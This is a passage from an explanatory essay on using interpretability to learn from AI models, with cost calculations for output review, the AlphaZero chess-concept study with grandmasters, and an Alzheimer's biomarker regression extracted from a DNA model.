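The figure of 340 is correct only if the team has found every shortcut that matters. Suppose it missed one, and the model's accuracy falls to 60% on some of the 80 accepted cases when that shortcut stops working. Each of those cases then costs 40 on average instead of 3. Five such cases would raise the total to 525, more than the cost of reviewing everything. The limits on use would not flag these cases, because they meet the stated condition. A random audit of accepted outputs might reveal the problem, but only after some errors had done harm.

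The guide is partly to blame for this loss. Without it, the team would have reviewed everything, and the missed shortcut would have cost nothing. But the possibility of a miss does not make the guide a bad choice. If the missed shortcut affected ten of the 80 cases, the total would be 710. With a probability m of such a miss, the expected cost is

340 + 370m

This is below 500 if m is less than about 0.43. A team that has tested its model carefully, by intervention and on local data, can reasonably hope for an m below that.

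Extracted rules offer some protection here, because people can apply only the rules that someone has extracted. But they can still mistake a shortcut for real knowledge and apply it, as a hospital might have done with the asthma rule.

### Errors that spread beyond one case

The calculation changes if one error can do harm far beyond the case at hand. A wrong X-ray reading usually harms one patient, but an error by an agent that controls a hospital's computer network could harm everyone in the building.

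In the example, accepting a sound case instead of reviewing it saves 2 on average. If each accepted output also has a probability ε of causing a much larger harm H, the expected harm outweighs that saving once εH exceeds 2. When H is 1 million, the threshold for ε is 2 in a million. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is lower, a team would need to test about 1.5 million cases without finding such an error, and those cases would have to include the conditions that trigger it.

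Reviewing every output may not be enough either, since an agent's action can take effect before anyone reads it. The average outcome also becomes a poor basis for the decision if the harm is irreversible, because no number of later benefits can make up for it. Microscope AI has the most to offer under these conditions, because a guide lowers the probability of an error but leaves the model able to cause one.

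### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

The best-known attempt to teach people what a model has learned is Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. AlphaZero is a program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. The researchers looked for concepts in its activations that human players did not already use:

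1. They collected positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, preferred different moves.
2. For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with lines it rated lower, and looked for a direction v in the activations that separated them.
3. They tested whether each concept could be taught to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero. This step removed 97.6% of the concepts.
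4. They kept a concept only if activations from AlphaZero's own games described it better than activations from human games did. This removed another 27.1% of those left.

Fewer than 2% of the original concepts survived both filters. In the second step, the direction had to satisfy

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

after every move, where z⁺ is the list of activations on the preferred line and z⁻ the list on a worse one. Suppose the activations after one move are (3, 1) on the preferred line and (1, 4) on the other. The direction (1, 0) gives 3 and 1, so it passes. The direction (0, 1) gives 1 and 4, so it fails. The method favours directions that use few of the numbers, which helps to leave out irrelevant information.

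Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve puzzles based on the surviving concepts. Next, they studied AlphaZero's solutions before trying new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Altogether, they solved 25% of the puzzles before the lesson and 47% after it. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did equally well on three and did worse on two.

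In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved it further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. That advance weakened Black's king enough for White to sacrifice the queen later and come out ahead. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

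This is encouraging evidence that people can learn something from a network's internals, but it comes from only four players. The researchers acknowledge that the lesson may simply have prompted the players to look for stranger moves. A comparison group that studied unusual AlphaZero moves unconnected to any of the concepts would help settle this.

The study also falls well short of replacing the model. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, and after the lesson the grandmasters still chose a different move on more than half of the puzzles. The players also learned from AlphaZero's moves and never saw a description of the concept. The researchers used the model's internals to help choose which moves to show them.

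Players also kept using chess programs. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) note in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, an earlier version of the paper, that these programs play a key role in players' preparation. Go had a similar history. In a later review of Hubinger's post, Daniel Filan wrote that go programs had changed how people played, but that he knew of no new go knowledge that had come from looking inside them. Players had learned from the programs' moves and their estimates of who was winning.

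Some of a strong network's knowledge may also be hard to put in human terms. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50% to 65% in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength. This shows that the concepts in the deeper layers are not the ones players already have, though people might still be able to learn them.

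### Eleven numbers from a seven-billion-parameter model

A small model can sometimes do the task in place of the original model. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* concerns Pleiades, a 7-billion-parameter model that the company Prima Mente trained on human DNA and the chemical marks attached to it. A classifier built on Pleiades detects Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in the blood. Earlier research had linked the disease to changes in methylation, one of these marks, so the researchers expected the classifier to rely on methylation.

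Probes showed that Pleiades represented both methylation and the length of each fragment. To find out which the classifier used, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder and measured how much each of its features contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length.

The researchers then built a logistic regression that did not need Pleiades. They calculated seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of DNA, which gave 2,478 candidates, and kept the 11 they selected most consistently. They trained the regression on 81 people and tested it on 25 people from a separate group.

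| Information used | AUROC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Cell types the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

A regression with 11 terms is easy to read, and it performs the same task as the large model's classifier. But the intervals are so wide that fragment length's performance could range from barely better than guessing to nearly perfect. They also overlap, so it is uncertain whether fragment length works better than methylation.

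Goodfire warns that fragment length might reflect how the samples were collected instead of the disease. If so, the regression would rely on a shortcut taken from the original model. Extraction would still have helped, because biologists can investigate fragment length directly, but could not do the same with the model's 7 billion parameters.

Goodfire presents the result as a way to decide which hypotheses to test first. According to its *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer’s detection*, Prima Mente wanted to narrow down the signals its model might be using so that it could validate them and move towards regulatory approval. Prima Mente shows no sign of replacing Pleiades with the regression. The news outlet GEN reports that Prima Mente is also building a virtual cell model to look for drug targets.

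### Where extraction can work

Whether people can do without a model depends first on how compact its knowledge is. The trigonometric formula that Nanda and colleagues found can replace the network that adds numbers modulo 113, but those sums never required a network. The Alzheimer's regression is a more useful example, if it holds up in larger groups. Recognising a collapsed lung on an X-ray probably takes far more than 11 numbers. For tasks like that, a team is much more likely to find one fact it can use to decide when to doubt the model than everything it would need to replace the model.

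The time available for each decision matters most when a person has to apply the knowledge. A regression runs faster than the model it came from, so it suits even a busy laboratory. A chess concept takes study to learn and careful thought to apply. It is valuable to grandmasters because the rules forbid them to consult a program during a game. A bank that checks thousands of card payments a minute cannot use knowledge in that form, but it could use a guide that sends doubtful payments to its staff.

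When a doctor reads a classifier's outputs, reviewing every output gives nearly as much protection as not deploying the classifier. Not deploying it also loses the savings on cases it handles soundly, so a guide to when to rely on it is usually the better choice. An agent is used for its actions, such as repairing a program or operating a robot, and a list of facts cannot replace them. People could learn from a predictive model and act for themselves, but more slowly. Refusing to deploy an agent therefore gives up more than refusing to deploy a classifier, but it also prevents more harm, because a guide may not catch a bad action in time.

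An organisation does not have to choose one approach permanently. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes interpretability as a way to learn from a model as well as to audit and control it. The same inspection can serve both purposes. If larger studies confirm that fragment length tracks Alzheimer's disease, laboratories could use the regression for routine tests and keep Pleiades for research. If fragment length instead reflects how the blood samples were handled, the regression would be useless, but Prima Mente would have learned when not to rely on Pleiades.
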